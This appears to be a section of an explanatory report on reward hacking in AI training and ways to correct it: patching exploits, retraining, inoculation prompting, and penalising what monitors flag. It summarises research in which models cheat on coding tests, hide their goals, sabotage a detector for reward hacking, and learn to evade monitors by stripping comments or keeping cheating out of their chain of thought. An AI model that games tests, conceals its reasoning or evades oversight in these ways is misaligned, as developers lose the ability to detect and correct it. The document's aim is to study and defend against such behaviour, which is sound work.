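Suppose the grader in the discount example restores the original tests, so editing them earns nothing. The agent can still pass by adding a line that returns 90 whenever the price is 100, which leaves the discount broken for every other order. If the grader also tests some hidden prices, that trick stops working, and the agent's best shortcut may be to look for those prices on the disk. Each patch closes a known exploit but leaves the agent with a new proxy. Beigi and colleagues saw the same effect when they blocked two exploits and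 the third replaced them.

Patching needn't go on forever. A learning algorithm picks up a shortcut when it is easier to find than the honest solution. Taking 10 percent off a price is easy, so after a patch or two the honest repair is probably the easiest way to get full marks. Patching is much less promising when the agent can't do the task honestly, as with the ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved. Each patch then just leads the agent to look for another shortcut, and the developer would do better to remove the task or give credit for reporting that it can't be done.

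OpenAI says it has patched "a vast majority of reward hacks that OpenAI has observed", but that some still slip through, especially as its training tasks get more complex and its models more capable. It gives no figures for either claim.

The share of observed exploits that a company has patched doesn't account for the exploits it missed. Suppose a company's training tasks contain 100 exploits, and staff notice 60 of them and patch 57. The company can truthfully say that it has patched 95 percent of the exploits it observed, while 43 remain open. The agent that copied a hidden software library during training used an exploit that OpenAI noticed only when it went back to look after the break-in.

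It can also be unclear whether a behavior needs a patch. Most of the cheating OpenAI sees is finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. An employee who did that would often be thanked, and OpenAI concedes that it sometimes wants its agents to find shortcuts too. A patch that forbids all searching would make the agent worse at ordinary work.

People also have to step in often enough, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the agent keeps learning from the faulty reward until somebody repairs it. OpenAI now plans thresholds for deciding whether to contain a problem immediately, repair it during the training run, or repair it before the next one. If it waits for the next run, it still has to deal with the model the current run produced.

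### When the agent has learned more than the trick

Changing a model's instructions takes less work than changing the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software of its public products. However, the learned behaviour remains in the model and may return under different instructions.

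Developers can also withdraw the model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, and of the models derived from it. Withdrawal reliably corrects the error if the company finds every copy, but it also discards everything useful the model had learned.

Retraining is meant to remove the cheating and keep the abilities. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, studied what retraining may have to remove. They took a model that had not yet had safety training and taught it about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. One cheat ended the test program early with a code that means success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen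 because the cheats worked on them.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned that it should hide its real ones and give a reassuring answer. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs.

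They suspect that the model had learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct in the text it was originally trained on. Learning to cheat then made it behave more like the sort of character who cheats.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using chatbot-style conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only with chat questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

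Three other measures did work, including preventing the model from cheating during training, so that there was no cheating to spread, and broadening the safety training to include examples that resembled agents' work as well as chat.

In the third measure, inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The suspected explanation is that cheating no longer broke any rules, so the model did not learn to act as a character who breaks them.

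Inoculation therefore corrects the spread of cheating but not the cheating itself, since the model's programs still didn't work. It also requires the developer to suspect, before training on a task, that the task can be gamed, although a general permission to cheat wouldn't have to name the exploit.

The experiment shows that cheating learned on realistic training tasks can spread, but not how often it does. The researchers supplied the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks, and several of their tests of misbehaviour used invented situations. Even so, the result is a good reason to repair a flawed reward early, because a developer who waits may have to find and correct behaviour that looks nothing like the original exploit.

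### Penalising what a monitor flags

A direct way to stop cheating during training is to subtract points whenever a monitor detects it. Jiang and colleagues did this with the monitor that reads Qwen3-8B's internal states, which had been very accurate at detecting shortcuts in stored runs. The model's reward became

reward = R − λψ

R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor's score ψ runs from 0 for apparently honest work to 1 for an obvious shortcut, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives one series of their results on problems the model hadn't trained on.

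| Penalty λ | Reward for a passing cheat that the monitor scores at 1 | Passing programs that cheated | Honest passes as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

An accurate monitor can have no effect on training if the penalty for cheating is too small. An honest failure that the monitor scores at 0 earns nothing. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, a cheat earns half a point even when the monitor is certain about it, so cheating remains the better choice on problems the model can't solve. With λ at 10, a cheat that is caught earns far less than an honest failure.

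Across all runs with λ at 2 or 10, the share of passing programs that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. The monitor also continued to detect the remaining cheating as the model changed. This is the most encouraging result on retraining so far, but it comes from one small model, 120 to 360 training steps, and instructions that encouraged shortcuts.

Programs that didn't cheat weren't always correct. Between 27 and 32 percent of attempts passed the visible tests without cheating, but only 16 to 17 percent passed a set of hidden tests without cheating. Although the penalty removed most of the cheating, the visible tests were still a weak proxy for working code.

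*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a more worrying result. A reasoning model being trained on coding tasks often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. A second language model read that reasoning and detected much more of the cheating than it could from the actions alone. The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the reward, so the first model lost points when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat.

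A little training with this penalty helped. With more training, the agent kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it, and the monitor lost most of its ability to detect the cheating.

Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a flag subtracts 2. An agent that cheats and writes about it gets 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that tries honestly and succeeds three times in ten averages 0.3. An agent that cheats without writing about it gets 1. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, and here that is cheating without writing about it. The agent needs no intent to deceive, just as the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera had none.

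### The monitor becomes part of the reward

Both experiments put a monitor's verdict into the reward. This makes the monitor part of the specification, so the agent can game it like any other part. The monitor's mistakes then not only leave some cheating undetected but also lead training to reinforce that cheating.

Jiang and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen with a simpler monitor, which judged programs by the words in them. At first it rated cheating programs as more suspicious than honest ones 96 percent of the time. By step 240 of training against it, that figure had fallen to 14 percent, so it usually rated the cheating program as more honest. Of 344 cheating programs, 339 scored below 0.5 for suspicion. Most of them no longer contained any comments, which the monitor had apparently relied on. Cheating returned during training, in 46 percent of the programs that passed.

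The outcome depends partly on whether the agent can satisfy the monitor without giving up the cheat. An agent can delete comments or leave a plan out of its chain of thought and still cheat. Another of Jiang's detectors looked at the structure of the finished files, including whether the tests had changed, and the model didn't learn to evade it within 240 steps. An agent that cheats by changing tests can't easily evade a check for changed tests. Internal states also seem harder to disguise than words, but Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade monitors of internal states too.

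One way to address this difficulty is to keep some monitors out of training. In the experiment with the word-based detector, the reward did not depend on the monitor of internal states, which still flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts that the detector missed. A developer who had used that monitor only for checking would have known that the penalty had failed.

A reserve monitor can still become less reliable. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, the choice favours versions whose cheating the monitor misses. This effect is much weaker than that of training against the monitor for thousands of steps, so the monitor should stay reliable for much longer. A careful developer would still test it occasionally on cases of cheating that people have confirmed by other means.

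Baker and colleagues recommended only that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought itself, even if this means accepting a model that misbehaves somewhat more for now. Developers can still penalise bad actions, but this only partly protects the chain of thought, because an agent penalised for an action may also become less likely to write the reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI's plans after the break-in include both chain-of-thought monitors that alert staff and new reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. The plans don't specify whether the reward models will take the chain of thought as input. If they do, they could weaken the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to alert staff.

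When a monitor flags an exploit, developers can also fix the task instead of penalizing the agent. For example, if an agent copies a hidden library, they can move the library out of reach and keep the monitor's output out of the reward. The agent then gains nothing by disguising the copying, because it can no longer copy, and the monitor stays as useful as it was before. This is slower than an automatic penalty, since somebody has to understand each exploit, and it works only for exploits that a patch can close.
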